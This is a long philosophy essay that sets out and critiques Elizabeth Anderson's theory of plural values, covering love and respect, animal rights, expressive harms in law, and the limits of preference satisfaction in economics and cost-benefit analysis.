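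One could reply that the daughter loves her father badly, because loving someone properly includes respecting him. Velleman's theory supports this reply. If love and respect respond to the same worth, then the daughter, in deceiving her father, is overlooking what she loves in him. We also expect respect in love between adults. Most of us would say that a husband who managed his wife with kind lies was failing her as a husband, however much he cared about her health.

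The reply is less convincing about love in general. Parents are right to stop a four-year-old from swimming alone, whatever she has decided, and doing so doesn't make their love deficient. When she is twenty, they may love her just as much, but respect requires them to let her decide. If respecting her choices were simply part of loving her, it would be puzzling that parents can love a small child well while overruling her. It seems that love and respect have separate standards, and that adults who love each other should meet both.

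This doesn't settle what the daughter should do. She could tell her father how frightened she is, or offer to go with him and sit on the beach. Either would be loving and respectful. But if he is stubborn and hates company, she may have to choose between respecting his decision and keeping him safe.

### Admiration and honor

Admiration, unlike love, depends on some excellence in the person admired. A violin student who admires a soloist listens for how she plays, and perhaps practices what he hears. If he later hears a better violinist, he may admire the first one less without being disloyal, whereas a husband who transferred his love in the same way would be disloyal. One can also admire someone without liking him or having appraisal respect for him, as when one admires a forger's skill but thinks him a crook. People fail at admiration when they envy the person instead, or when they flatter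 her, which only imitates admiration.

A student can admire a soloist without anybody knowing, but he can't honor her that way because, as Anderson points out, honoring somebody takes a social setting in which people understand certain gestures as honoring, such as standing up when a judge comes in or giving a medal. (Philosophers use the word differently when they contrast honoring a *value*, such as honesty, with promoting it.) Honor may be for a deed, in which case only the person who did it merits the medal, or for an office, as when a soldier salutes a captain he despises and later salutes the captain's replacement. The obvious way to fail at honor is to insult someone, but ceremony can fail too. For example, a company does little to honor a dead employee by naming a meeting room after him while fighting his widow over the pension.

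### What animals merit

Animals are a hard case for any list of modes of valuing. Kant classed them among the things we may use. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard explains that his theory of rights seems to leave them out because rights, on his account, protect the freedom to choose one's own way of life, which animals that cannot reason apparently lack. She nevertheless argues for animal rights on Kantian grounds. Anderson starts instead from the variety of attitudes that animals merit.

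In *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, Anderson (2004) compares three groups of people who think nonhuman life matters in itself. Supporters of animal welfare, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, think that a creature counts if it can suffer, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. Supporters of animal rights, such as Tom Regan, hold that animals with richer capacities, including emotions, a will and some sense of their own future, have rights that greater benefits to others cannot override. Environmentalists care mainly about species, ecosystems and other living wholes.

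Animal welfare, animal rights and environmentalism can conflict. Suppose that dreadful experiments on a few thousand chimpanzees would lead to drugs that saved millions of people from AIDS. As Anderson points out, a supporter of animal welfare should accept the experiments, while a supporter of animal rights must reject them. In Hawaii, where feral pigs are destroying the rainforest, environmentalists want hunters to kill the pigs, which would violate the pigs' right to life if they have one. Environmentalists would also consider it a catastrophe to eliminate predators, but some writers have argued for doing so on the basis of animal rights, provided that contraception or some other painless method could keep down the numbers of their prey.

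Anderson thinks each group has found a genuine ground of value, but none has found a principle of action that does justice to all three. Ireland Moore (2005), in *A Review of Animal Rights*, summarizes the corresponding attitudes as sympathy for animals, respect for animals and wonder at nature. These attitudes differ on whether one animal can replace another. If a mouse dies and an equally happy one takes its place, total welfare stays the same and the ecosystem barely changes. Only someone who respects the individual mouse has grounds to say that the second does not make up for the loss of the first.

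Much of Anderson's essay is about the *argument from marginal cases*. Babies and people with severe dementia do not reason better than some animals, yet eating them, caging them for our convenience or subjecting them to disabling experiments would violate their rights. According to the argument, these rights rest on some capacity that such people share with animals, such as the capacity to suffer, so animals with that capacity have the same rights. Anderson denies that rights follow directly from capacities.

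Anderson imagines a parrot that can learn as much language as a toddler, and some human beings who will never learn more than that. She says these people have a right to language lessons, but the parrot does not. Singer can explain this by looking at interests instead of capacities, because a person needs language to live among people and a parrot gets on very well without it. Anderson thinks he is partly right, but she also describes a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who recognizes nobody, not even herself. Her relatives visit the nursing home and find her naked, eating from a bowl like a dog. They are horrified, and only partly because of the hygiene. Washing her, dressing her and combing her hair keep her fit for human company, whereas dressing up a dog and feeding it with a spoon would be making fun of it. Anderson thinks dogs have a dignity too, and that spraying graffiti on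 a dog's fur offends against it, but their dignity requires different things.

The case of the Alzheimer's patient also shows that respect involves more than reasoning with people and leaving them to decide. She has no decisions left to make, but the staff plainly still have something to respect.

Anderson's other cases concern relations between animals and people. If a pod of dolphins is starving because its food supply has collapsed, sympathy is a good reason to feed them, but in her view they have no right to our food. An equally intelligent toddler does, because the toddler was born into a human society, which can settle who has to provide for whom. Pets, farm animals and zoo animals also have this right, since people have taken them in and left them no other way to live. Some animals earn further rights by learning to live with us. Anderson cites the animal trainer Vicki Hearne, who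 describes how a horse and an inexperienced rider gradually learn to understand each other by touch, and how a dog earns the freedom of the house by learning what not to jump on.

We can't come to any such arrangement with rats in the house, because their interests conflict with ours and they are unable to adapt. Anderson therefore thinks that we may drive them out or kill them, even painfully if necessary, though we may not torture them for fun. She finds it hard to believe that our interests simply outweigh theirs, since a painful death seems worse than droppings in the bedroom. That is a fair objection to anyone who weighs interests impartially and still poisons rats, but someone could accept the weighing and give up the poison. Anderson says that this would amount to surrender, though for a householder with a few mice it might just mean some inconvenience.

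Other philosophers have also sought to defend animals without the comparison to racism that often accompanies the argument from marginal cases. In *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, Chappell defends the inherent value of animals by appealing to love and attention. *Admiring Animals* explores whether admiration could be the basis of animals' moral status, using Linda Zagzebski's theory that we understand morality through the exemplars we admire. Admiration might help elephants a good deal, but it is less likely to help a battery hen, which merits relief from its suffering whether or not anyone finds it admirable. Anderson's approach can use both proposals without relying on either alone.

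### Do many responses require many values?

Anderson infers from the variety of fitting responses that there are many values. Christine Swanton makes a similar argument in *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003). She opposes the idea that the right response to a thing depends only on how much value it has. How we should nurture, respect, love or protect things, she says, may also depend on their other features and their relation to us (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For Swanton, value is only one basis for a moral response, along with status, bonds between people, and what is good for someone. We appreciate a painting for its value, respect a judge because of her status and love a brother because of a bond. On this view, a brother needn't have any special value to merit love. Anderson would say that he is valuable simply because it makes sense to love him.

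Monists believe in one ultimate value, such as well-being. They can explain our varied responses by our different relationships and skills, though Swanton thinks they can appeal only to the different degrees in which things have this value. Suppose a boy breaks his leg. His mother should sit with him and hold his hand, the surgeon should set the leg and tell the parents the truth about how well it will heal, and the neighbor might offer to feed the cat. It would be strange for them to swap roles, yet all of them may be responding to the same value, the boy's well-being. Velleman, who is not a utilitarian, likewise thinks that a single value merits respect from everyone and love from a few.

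So the inference is not valid as it stands. The pluralist has to argue that a plurality of values *explains* our responses better than one value does, and the painting is a better example of this than the boy. The painting has no well-being, so a monist about well-being must say that appreciating it makes sense because the experience is good for us. That is the wrong kind of reason, like the demon's threat. Plenty of bad paintings might do you just as much good if you could bring yourself to enjoy them, but they would not merit appreciation as a result. Monists could avoid the problem by choosing a more abstract value that the boy and the painting can share, perhaps goodness itself. But they would then need to explain why we should respond to goodness by looking closely at the painting and by bandaging the boy, and they would have to mention the painting's beauty and the boy's pain.

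Philip Pettit, a consequentialist, has proposed a different kind of unity. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's 2015 book of the same name, Hurley explains that Pettit thinks love, virtue and respect share one structure. Each provides some simple benefit *robustly*, meaning that the person would go on providing it if circumstances changed. A friend favors you and would still do so if it became inconvenient. An honest person tells you the truth and would do so even if a lie paid better. Someone who respects you leaves you alone, and not just because she happens to have no reason to interfere. According to Pettit, we value all of them for the security they give us against other people's whims.

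Hurley objects that someone could condition a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favor him even more reliably than his friends do. He might be glad of the stranger's help, but he wouldn't think he had gained a friend. Friendship also involves care, trust and intimacy. Pettit could require the favor to come from affection rather than conditioning. But his account of friendship would then rely heavily on affection, and respect, which does not require affection, would no longer look so similar to friendship.

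Whether these arguments establish "many values" depends on what the phrase means. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, distinguishes the view that more than one property makes things good from the stronger view that there is more than one kind of goodness. A hedonist thinks every good thing is good because it is an episode of pleasure or contains some. A pluralist of the weaker sort explains the goodness of pleasure, beauty and friendship differently, but may think that all three are good in the same sense. The variety of fitting responses is decent evidence for this weaker view, since we cite different features of a painting, a stranger and a boy in pain when we say what response each merits. It is not conclusive, because a monist may hold that some of these features, such as being someone's son, affect only who should respond and how, without making anything good.

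The stronger view follows from Anderson's theory. If to be valuable is to merit valuing, and respect and appreciation are different kinds of valuing, then meriting respect and meriting appreciation are two kinds of value. A monist could reply that there is just one kind of value, which is meriting some mode of valuing *or other*. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought that a property made up of alternatives could be of no interest. It also wouldn't give monists the single quantity they usually want, one that things have more or less of.

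Monists can still argue that one value is a simpler explanation than seven. Patricia Marino, cited in the encyclopedia, answers that if there are several values, the explanation that mentions several is better because it is true. This will not persuade anyone who is unsure how many there are. But Anderson doesn't need to settle that question. If a monist agrees that strangers merit respect and paintings merit appreciation, he agrees with her that goods differ in how we should value them, even if he traces all their value to one source. A monist who regards respect and appreciation merely as useful habits does not agree with her, because he would have to recommend replacing them if he found more useful ones.

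## How actions express attitudes, and who judges whether they make sense

Standing when a judge enters the courtroom honors the judge only because people understand it that way, and Anderson thinks valuing typically depends on shared understanding like this. In her theory, an action is rational when it adequately expresses fitting attitudes. An action expresses an attitude when it meets expressive norms, which are shared social rules about which conduct counts as showing that attitude.

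In passages that Piper quotes, Anderson makes two demands on anyone who claims to value something. First, he must act on his attitude, so that the relationship it implies comes to exist in the world. A man who says he loves his brother but hasn't called him in ten years, though nothing prevented him, fails to do this. Second, people must be able to recognize his actions as showing his regard. Anderson concludes that each mode of valuing is possible only among people who have norms for it. A student could not honor her teacher in a place with no customs of honoring, however highly she thought of him.

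Piper agrees about honor but finds it a misleading example. Honoring someone is a public act that requires no particular feeling, as we saw with the soldier who salutes a captain he despises. Like promising, it can't exist without a convention. But people can admire and appreciate things in private. So even if Anderson is right about honor, she needs another argument to show that nobody could love or appreciate anything without shared norms for showing it.

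### Reasons, causes and messages

Anderson and Richard Pildes, a law professor, later worked out what she meant by "express." In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), they explain that an action expresses a state of mind by manifesting it in a form that people can recognize. Expressing a state of mind is different from being caused by it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement, and musicians can play sad music without feeling sad. An action can also express a state of mind that the person doesn't mean to communicate, as when a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with a purse. Claiming to have an attitude may not express it. If a government put up signs in public restrooms saying that Jews were welcome, the signs might well express unease about Jews.

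On this account, what links an attitude to an action is the reason for which the person acts. Anderson and Pildes adapt an example from Korsgaard. One woman stays away from her mother in the hospital because she has a contagious illness. Another stays away because she finds hospitals unpleasant. A third avoids television because she finds that unpleasant. The first two women do the same thing, and the last two have the same goal, yet only the second seems to do anything wrong. She is callous because she treats her own discomfort as a good enough reason not to visit her mother. An expressive norm therefore has this basic form:

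Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A.

An action that expresses an attitude usually has some other goal. A daughter who loves her mother, for example, should visit to cheer her up rather than to express that love. Anderson and Pildes compare expressive norms to the rules of grammar, which govern what we say without telling us to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible. They also deny that their theory ignores consequences, since disregarding what will happen to people is one way of not caring about them.

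Good intentions are not enough to meet the norms. Teenagers who honk late at night to pick up a friend mean the neighbors no harm, but they are being inconsiderate. A visitor from another culture may show disrespect by failing to shake hands when he doesn't know he should. A critic who has trouble imagining that a novelist is capable of sophistication may treat the novel with contempt without realizing it.

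Anderson and Pildes think an action's public meaning must be *recognizable*, but people may not have recognized it yet. Neither the person who acts, the person on the receiving end, nor the public decides what the action means. Not long ago, most Americans thought a man could respectfully compliment the women in his office on their looks. Anderson and Pildes think these compliments were insulting even before people generally saw them that way. Working men took it for granted that attraction and rivalry had no place in their business dealings with each other, so the compliments treated women as less than serious colleagues. People could have seen this by thinking harder about how the habit fitted with the office's other customs.

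This lets Anderson criticize some of a society's norms by appealing to others. It also makes public meaning less definite than the courtroom example suggests. Two people who know everything about an office may still disagree about whether a particular compliment was insulting, and they can't settle the matter by taking a poll.

### The clown pin

Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelight dinner and gives her a small jewel box. She seems to expect a ring, but inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it, and a voice suggests that he call a florist next time. Perhaps he meant that he is a clown and is giving himself to her, or that he loves the clown in her and not the self-important person she pretends to be. He plainly values her, but he has failed to convey how. Piper adds that even sophisticated people sometimes can find nothing to say or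 do that shows how grateful they are. Others hide their feelings deliberately. If conforming to shared norms were necessary for valuing, none of these people would have the attitudes they are hiding or struggling to express.

Anderson and Pildes's account allows for such cases. They mention a bumbling lover whose awkwardness repels the woman he is infatuated with, and say he expresses his love poorly, which implies that he has it. They do hold that an attitude is not fully real until it is expressed in some way. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her does not actually love her. But the requirement is modest, since a man who hides his love for a married woman all his life could meet it by keeping quiet for the sake of her peace of mind.

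Anderson's original claim may also be less demanding than Piper makes it. The claim is that valuing requires a social setting with norms for it, which can be true even if some attempts break those norms. The man in the commercial follows most of them. Viewers can tell from the candles and the jewel box that he is trying to show love, which is also why the clown looks like a mistake.

Piper's question about where new ways of valuing come from is harder to answer. Anderson writes that if a society lacks the norms its members need to express attitudes they endorse, it is rational to invent some. But then, as Piper points out, they must have the attitudes before the norms exist. Anderson could reply that people make new norms out of old ones. The first people to leave flowers at the scene of a fatal road accident were doing something new, but others could understand it because people already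 put flowers on graves. This explains how a new gesture can make sense to onlookers, but it does not show that the grief or love behind it depended on a norm. Anderson would do better to give up that claim. She can still hold that people need shared norms to express their attitudes adequately.

### Seven rules for exchanging reasons

One can express an attitude perfectly well and still be foolish to have it. Suppose a man has kept his late father's workshop exactly as it was, down to the pencil on the bench. His sister thinks this is morbid and wants to give the tools away. For Anderson, whether his attitude makes sense depends on whether people exchanging reasons would come to endorse it. Piper reports the seven rules that she lays down for the exchange:

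1. The participants acknowledge that there may always be a gap between the attitudes they have and the rational ones.
2. They acknowledge one another's equal authority to criticize and make proposals.
3. They exclude nobody who is competent to take part.
4. They apply reasons consistently, to their own proposals as well as to other people's.
5. They aim for agreement, or for a common point of view.
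6. They agree to work from reasons they all accept toward resolving their differences.
7. They have methods for introducing new considerations as reasons and for criticizing what they currently take to be reasons.

Under the fourth rule, the brother can't say that the workshop matters because it was their father's while dismissing the letters his sister keeps for the same reason. If she points out that their father hated waste, she is following the sixth rule, since the brother already cares what their father would have wanted. He might answer by describing the Saturdays he spent there as a boy. Anderson would count this as a justification, because she thinks people can defend an ideal by telling a story that gives it a point and shows what its critics have missed. They need not end up feeling the same way about the workshop. It seems enough for his sister to agree that it makes sense for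 *him* to keep it.

Anderson calls this process objective if people who follow the rules can reach agreement or at least make progress. They need some common ground to start from, though curiosity, trust and a willingness to try unfamiliar practices may be enough. The rules don't directly exclude the wrong kind of reason, such as the demon's threat, but participants could use the seventh rule to argue against such a reason.

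### The outsider to three cultures

Piper's most elaborate example is a man who grew up in one culture and now moves between two others. The three cultures are at odds, and he is an outsider in all of them. To survive, he has had to study their customs so closely that he knows each culture better than any of its members do, and he has no curiosity left. After repeated rejection and punishment, he trusts almost nobody. He values solitude, silence and activities that bring him face to face with death. He sees isolation as a reason in favor of a way of life, while his neighbors see it as a reason against. He knows their accepted ways of raising a new consideration but thinks only something drastic would get through to them, such as a piece of theater or an act of destruction. He is unwilling or unable to do such a thing, so he keeps his values to himself.

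Piper argues that the man's values may be perfectly rational although none of the three groups would endorse them. Anderson can accept this, because the common point of view in her theory is hypothetical. It doesn't matter that the man won't talk or that his neighbors wouldn't listen, provided that people who *did* follow the rules would agree that his attitudes make sense for him. Piper's readers are a fair approximation of such people. She says we would have to recognize the integrity of his perspective even if we did not share it. If she is right, he seems to have passed a test much like Anderson's.

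The example is more damaging to another of Anderson's claims, that we can make sense of ourselves only by participating in practices of justification. The outsider has given up these practices, yet he appears to understand himself better than most people do. He must once have learned from others how to give reasons, but that is a weaker claim than Anderson's.

Anderson also thinks self-understanding requires us to reform attitudes we cannot endorse. Piper observes that most people can't even stay on a low-cholesterol diet. Max, who finds his own vanity contemptible, may know exactly where it came from and still never get rid of it. If he could understand only the attitudes he endorsed or reformed, he could not understand the fault that troubles him most.

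Piper suggests a different test, by which an unusual value is rational if the person can explain it by his experiences, can cite it as a reason for what he does, and has values and experiences that cohere. No community, real or imagined, has to approve. She thinks this test makes it easier to see how a society's values change. People who move between classes or countries, or go to prison, often find that their values clash with those of the people around them, and some conclude that it is the community that should change.

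But her test is too easy to pass. A man whose family taught him to despise black people, and who has avoided any experience that might change his mind, could meet all of its conditions. Piper might accept this, since she says that a rational value need not be morally acceptable to anyone. Anderson can't accept it, because she explains what people merit by the attitudes it makes sense to have toward them. She needs the exchange of reasons to show that the man's contempt is mistaken.

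A 1995 review of Anderson's book in *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, argues that her account of rationality does not rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. The second and third rules exclude an openly racist conversation, in which white people refuse to hear anyone else. But people can disagree about who is competent to take part, and a group that works from reasons its members all accept may share a prejudice none of them notices. The reviewer adds that this failure to rule out racism neatly lets the theory account for racism's complexity.

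Anderson and Pildes describe a case that shows how easily such a prejudice can go unnoticed. A white man arriving at a hotel sees a black man by the entrance, wearing a business suit and carrying a briefcase. The driver takes him for a valet and hands him his car keys. He sincerely protests that he meant no offense, but he has still insulted the man. The driver could follow all seven rules with his friends for years without discovering his assumption, although he might discover it in a minute if the man with the briefcase joined them. Anderson can say that her hypothetical conversation always includes such people. But the driver still has to guess what they would say, and he will rely on the same assumptions that led him to hand over the keys.

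### Laws that express contempt

If beer bottles land on your lawn, you have to pick them up whether your neighbors tossed them there or a storm blew them out of the neighbors' trash can, but only in the first case has someone been rude to you. Anderson and Pildes call the rudeness an *expressive harm*, which people suffer when someone treats them according to a principle that expresses a wrong attitude toward them. They deny that we can add this harm to the nuisance of the litter and try to minimize the total. In their view, we should first make sure that we are acting on the right attitudes, and those attitudes will then tell us to look after people's other interests.

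Governments can also inflict expressive harms, if a government can have attitudes. Anderson and Pildes argue that a group has an attitude when its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. Everyone in a block association may dislike a resident, yet the association may be friendly to him because the members have agreed not to let personal dislikes guide it. Similarly, legislators who feel no contempt for black people can pass a contemptuous law to please white voters. But requiring joint commitment may be too strict. Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, objects that a law that passed only because of the legislators' racism should be invalid even if each acted on his own prejudice.

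One of the clearest legal examples comes from Richmond, Virginia, which was 52 percent black in 1970 and then annexed land that brought the figure down to 42 percent. The city also began electing its nine council members by ward instead of citywide. Four wards had large black majorities, which gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that this arrangement had no discriminatory effect, but it sent the case back to a lower court to find out whether the city had a discriminatory purpose, which would make the annexation illegal whatever its effects.

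Anderson and Pildes take the Richmond ruling to show that the law treats expressive harms as injuries in themselves. The ruling is good evidence of how American judges have sometimes reasoned, although, as they note, the Court later voted five to four to limit it to annexations. It is weaker evidence about morality. A judge who cared only about consequences might also forbid racist purposes, because officials who have them usually do damage eventually.

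The legal scholar Matthew Adler doubts that the meaning of a law matters morally in itself. He points out in *Expressive theories of law* (2000) that even a utilitarian can agree that officials ought to say certain things, if saying them will best satisfy people's preferences. Adler is arguing against those who think a law's meaning matters apart from such effects. Dan Kahan, for instance, objects to replacing prison with fines partly because a fine suggests that the offender may do what he did as long as he pays. According to Koppelman's summary, Adler starts with the satisfaction of preferences, then adds other goods, moral constraints and political principles, and at no stage finds that a law's meaning is wrong in itself. Laws that stigmatize people may damage their self-respect or social standing, but that depends on further facts, such as whether anyone notices the message.

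Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler was wrong to look for expression among moral considerations such as welfare. They say expressive norms govern *how* we take those considerations into account, just as multiplication is something we do with numbers and not a type of number. They also accuse Adler of confusing expression with speech. If a judge tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns him and then lets him go, the public will reasonably think the judge did not mean it.

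Much of this dispute turned out to come from different uses of the word "expressive". Adler replied in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism* that he had criticized only theories that give moral weight to a law's linguistic meaning, which is roughly what the law says or what officials intend to communicate by it. He had not tried to refute the view that the attitudes expressed in a law matter, and he agreed that the two sides had not been addressing the same claim. His argument therefore counts against people who think a law is wrong simply because of the message it sends, but it does not affect Anderson's theory of action.

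Two other legal scholars, Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman, raise a more serious difficulty for her. In remarks Koppelman quotes, they complain that Anderson and Pildes explain what expression is but don't argue that it matters in its own right. Koppelman tries to supply the argument. He imagines a bigoted ruler, King Rex, who stamps the papers of his black and Jewish subjects, fines them for walking in the park and denounces them in proclamations. Everyone else thinks Rex is an idiot. His subjects set up a fund that repays all the fines and makes up for any distress, and nobody's self-esteem or reputation suffers. Koppelman thinks Rex's laws still wrong the people they insult.

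To explain why, Koppelman appeals to an idea he finds in Rousseau and Hegel, that people have a basic need for others to recognize their worth. He retells a story about Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the Supreme Court. Some tourists who had wandered into the justices' private elevator took Marshall for the operator and asked for the first floor. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story afterward. He seems to have suffered no distress, yet the tourists had insulted him and had good reason to be embarrassed.

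Smith asked whether this is just another argument from consequences, since it appeals to a human need to explain why insult is wrong. Koppelman concedes that in a sense it is, but says Marshall had already been fully wronged before any consequences followed. He also makes a political argument, to which Smith's question does not apply. On the view he takes from Rousseau and Hegel, states exist largely to guarantee their citizens equal recognition, so Rex's laws contradict one of the main reasons for having a state. Koppelman describes this view without defending it, and someone who thinks states exist to keep people safe and prosperous need not accept it.

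The question had practical importance when Koppelman was writing, because Vermont had just created civil unions, which gave same-sex couples the tangible benefits of marriage but not the name. He asks readers who see nothing wrong with this to imagine that Virginia, before the Supreme Court struck down its ban on interracial marriage in 1967, had offered interracial couples civil unions instead. Those couples would almost certainly still have had something to complain about. Adler could say that withholding the name would have encouraged their neighbors to look down on them, and in the Virginia of the 1960s it surely would have. Koppelman invented Rex's kingdom to remove such effects, but a country where official contempt influences nobody is so unlike any real one that it is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to it.

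## Why satisfying preferences can miss what people value

Adler started with the satisfaction of people's preferences when he asked what makes a law good or bad. Some economists would stop there. On their view, we serve a person by giving her what she ranks higher, and the ranking is up to her. This view is attractively modest because it keeps officials and philosophers from telling other people what is good for them.

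Suppose Dana makes three payments in one day, and $12 is the most she would have paid in each case. She buys a mug on impulse at the till. She buys cigarettes, two weeks after her latest attempt to quit. She also gives to a strike fund for nurses at a hospital she has never visited. Anyone who wants only to satisfy her preferences has equal reason to help with all three. Yet by evening she has forgotten the mug, she would have thanked a friend for hiding the cigarettes, and she would have been ashamed to give the nurses nothing.

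Anderson objects that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so a whim, an addiction and a considered commitment count alike. The reasons also matter when Dana can't get what she wanted. If the strike fund has closed, she keeps her $12. Since that was the most she would have given, her preferences are satisfied just as well as if she had donated it. But she would probably feel that she had let the nurses down, and look for another way to help.

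A preference-based account could also include Dana's preferences about her preferences. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that people rank whole rankings, and Dana would surely rank being a person who doesn't want cigarettes above being one who does. But this higher ranking leaves out her reasons too. She may want to stop because of her lungs, or only because her boss disapproves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes using preferences as a stand-in for values in AI training, argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If so, someone who knows only Dana's preferences is missing the reasons and values that produced them.

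### Sympathy and commitment

Anderson developed this criticism in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), a paper on Sen's work. Sen had complained in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists use one word for what a person chooses, what she wants and what makes her better off. His example was the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, whose first principle of economics was that people act only from self-interest. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes Sen's reply that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which personal welfare "may be just one".

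Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can affect our choices. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, and you try to stop it partly for that reason, you are acting from *sympathy*. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from *commitment*. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic because it relieves the person's own distress or adds to her own pleasure. That is a peculiar use of "egoistic", and it need not mean that only commitment is altruistic. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that either can be altruistic.

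Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first says. The second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. If the first boy had been moved by sympathy, he would have no complaint, because his friend's enjoyment of the large apple would please him. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought it was the decent thing to do, and that he expected the same of his friend.

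So when people act from commitment, what they choose may not be what is good for them. An economist who infers Dana's welfare from her choices will conclude that she got at least $12 worth of benefit from the strike fund. But she may just be $12 poorer and content with that.

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that many factors influence choice, but thinks economists should keep a single concept of preference and study the factors that shape it. This is a sensible proposal about vocabulary, but it does not support the idea that serving people means satisfying their preferences. If duty and habit shape a preference as well as self-interest, satisfying it may not benefit the person who has it.

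### "What should we do?"

Sen showed that people act from commitment, but it remained unclear how they could rationally choose what they expect to be worse for themselves. Anderson's answer is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than they needed to be.

Ames and Bell are neighbors, and a blocked ditch floods both their gardens. Each can pay $500 to have half of the ditch cleared. Clearing either half saves each household $300 in damage. If both pay, each spends $500, saves $600 and gains $100. If only Ames pays, she spends $500 to save $300 and loses $200, while Bell gains $300 without spending anything. The table lists Ames's result first.

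| | Bell clears | Bell doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ames clears** | $100, $100 | −$200, $300 |
| **Ames doesn't** | $300, −$200 | $0, $0 |

Ames asks what *she* should do. If Bell clears his half, she gains $300 by doing nothing and only $100 by clearing hers. If he doesn't, she breaks even by doing nothing and loses $200 by clearing. Either way, she does $200 better by leaving the ditch alone. Bell reasons the same way, so neither of them clears the ditch and the gardens flood.

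Enough sympathy would solve the problem. Suppose Ames values each dollar of Bell's at *w* dollars of her own. If Bell clears, it is better for her to clear too when

100 + 100*w* > 300 − 200*w*, or *w* > ⅔.

If Bell does not clear the ditch, the condition is −200 + 300*w* > 0, which again gives *w* > ⅔. So a woman who cares half as much about her neighbor's money as about her own, which is much more than most people do, would still not clear it.

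In Anderson's solution, Ames and Bell can ask what *we* should do, which requires no sympathy between them. Together they have four plans to choose from, with total gains of $200, $100, $100 and $0. The best plan is for both to clear, so each does his or her part. The sums of money are the same as before, but the neighbors now treat the decision as a joint one. Anderson concludes that the question of who one is comes before any principle of rational choice. Someone who sees herself as an isolated individual has reason to maximize her own expected gain, while someone who sees herself as a member of a group has reason to act on principles that it would be rational for the group to adopt.

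Game theorists such as Ken Binmore would object that the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma should already include everything the players care about. On this view, if Ames clears her half, that shows she preferred to, and the table was wrong. One can define preference this way, but the definition doesn't help Ames decide whether to go by her own gain or by the plan that is best for them both, since whichever she chooses will turn out to be what she preferred.

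A more serious difficulty is that Ames can't form a "we" by herself. If Bell has told the whole street that he will let her do the work, there is no joint plan for her to take part in, and she would lose $200 by acting as though there were. She couldn't detect this problem by adding up the gains, because the total is $100 higher if she clears her half alone than if nobody clears anything. So Anderson's reasoning is safe only for people who have some reason to think the others see themselves as members too.

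The group's aim may also be bad. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, police question two criminals separately. If the criminals asked what they should do as a pair, both would keep quiet. Two companies could decide to fix prices by the same reasoning. Anderson has explained how commitment can be rational, but people still have to judge which groups and plans deserve it.

### What a small risk costs

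The dispute over preferences has practical consequences in cost–benefit analysis, which US agencies use to assess regulations. Officials list what a rule would change, estimate how much each change is worth to the people it affects, and compare the total with the cost. They usually measure what a change is worth to someone by her *willingness to pay*, the most she would give up to get it.

Safety has no price tag, so economists look for places where people trade it for money indirectly, above all in dangerous jobs. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, W. Kip Viscusi and other economists found that American workers who face an extra risk of death of one in 100,000 each year earn about $61 more. Imagine 100,000 such workers. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them in a year, and together they receive

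100,000 × $61 = $6.1 million.

Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the figure in the early 2000s, so it would have counted twenty lives saved as a $122 million benefit. A rule with only that benefit would have passed the test at a cost of $100 million and failed at $150 million. Each of the workers accepted a small risk for $61, but none agreed to die for $6.1 million, and the figure isn't the price of any particular person.

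Another method is to ask people what they would pay to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death. According to the New York Review of Books, a typical answer is around $100, or $10 million per life, but American regulators prefer evidence from markets because people may not think hard about hypothetical questions. More recent official figures are around $13 million. For rules that prolong life only briefly, economists also estimate the value of a single year of life. Viscusi's latest estimate, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026), is $600,000 to $800,000 if future years are discounted at 3 percent. Discounting at 10 percent more than doubles it.

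### Consumers and citizens

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, a chapter of her 1993 book, Anderson argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that officials who price them as commodities ignore their proper place in public life. Part of her argument concerns the conditions under which people accept risks.

In the early 1860s William Brewer, a member of a geological expedition in California, described the men who cleaned the condensers at the New Idria mercury mines. The job paid $20 a day, a high wage, and plenty of men volunteered, although three or four days of the work ruined many of them for life. A man who took this job because he had debts and no better prospects was choosing the best way open to him to meet his obligations. He had not judged that his health was worth $80, four days' pay, and he might gladly have voted for a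 law that made the owners ventilate the chambers.

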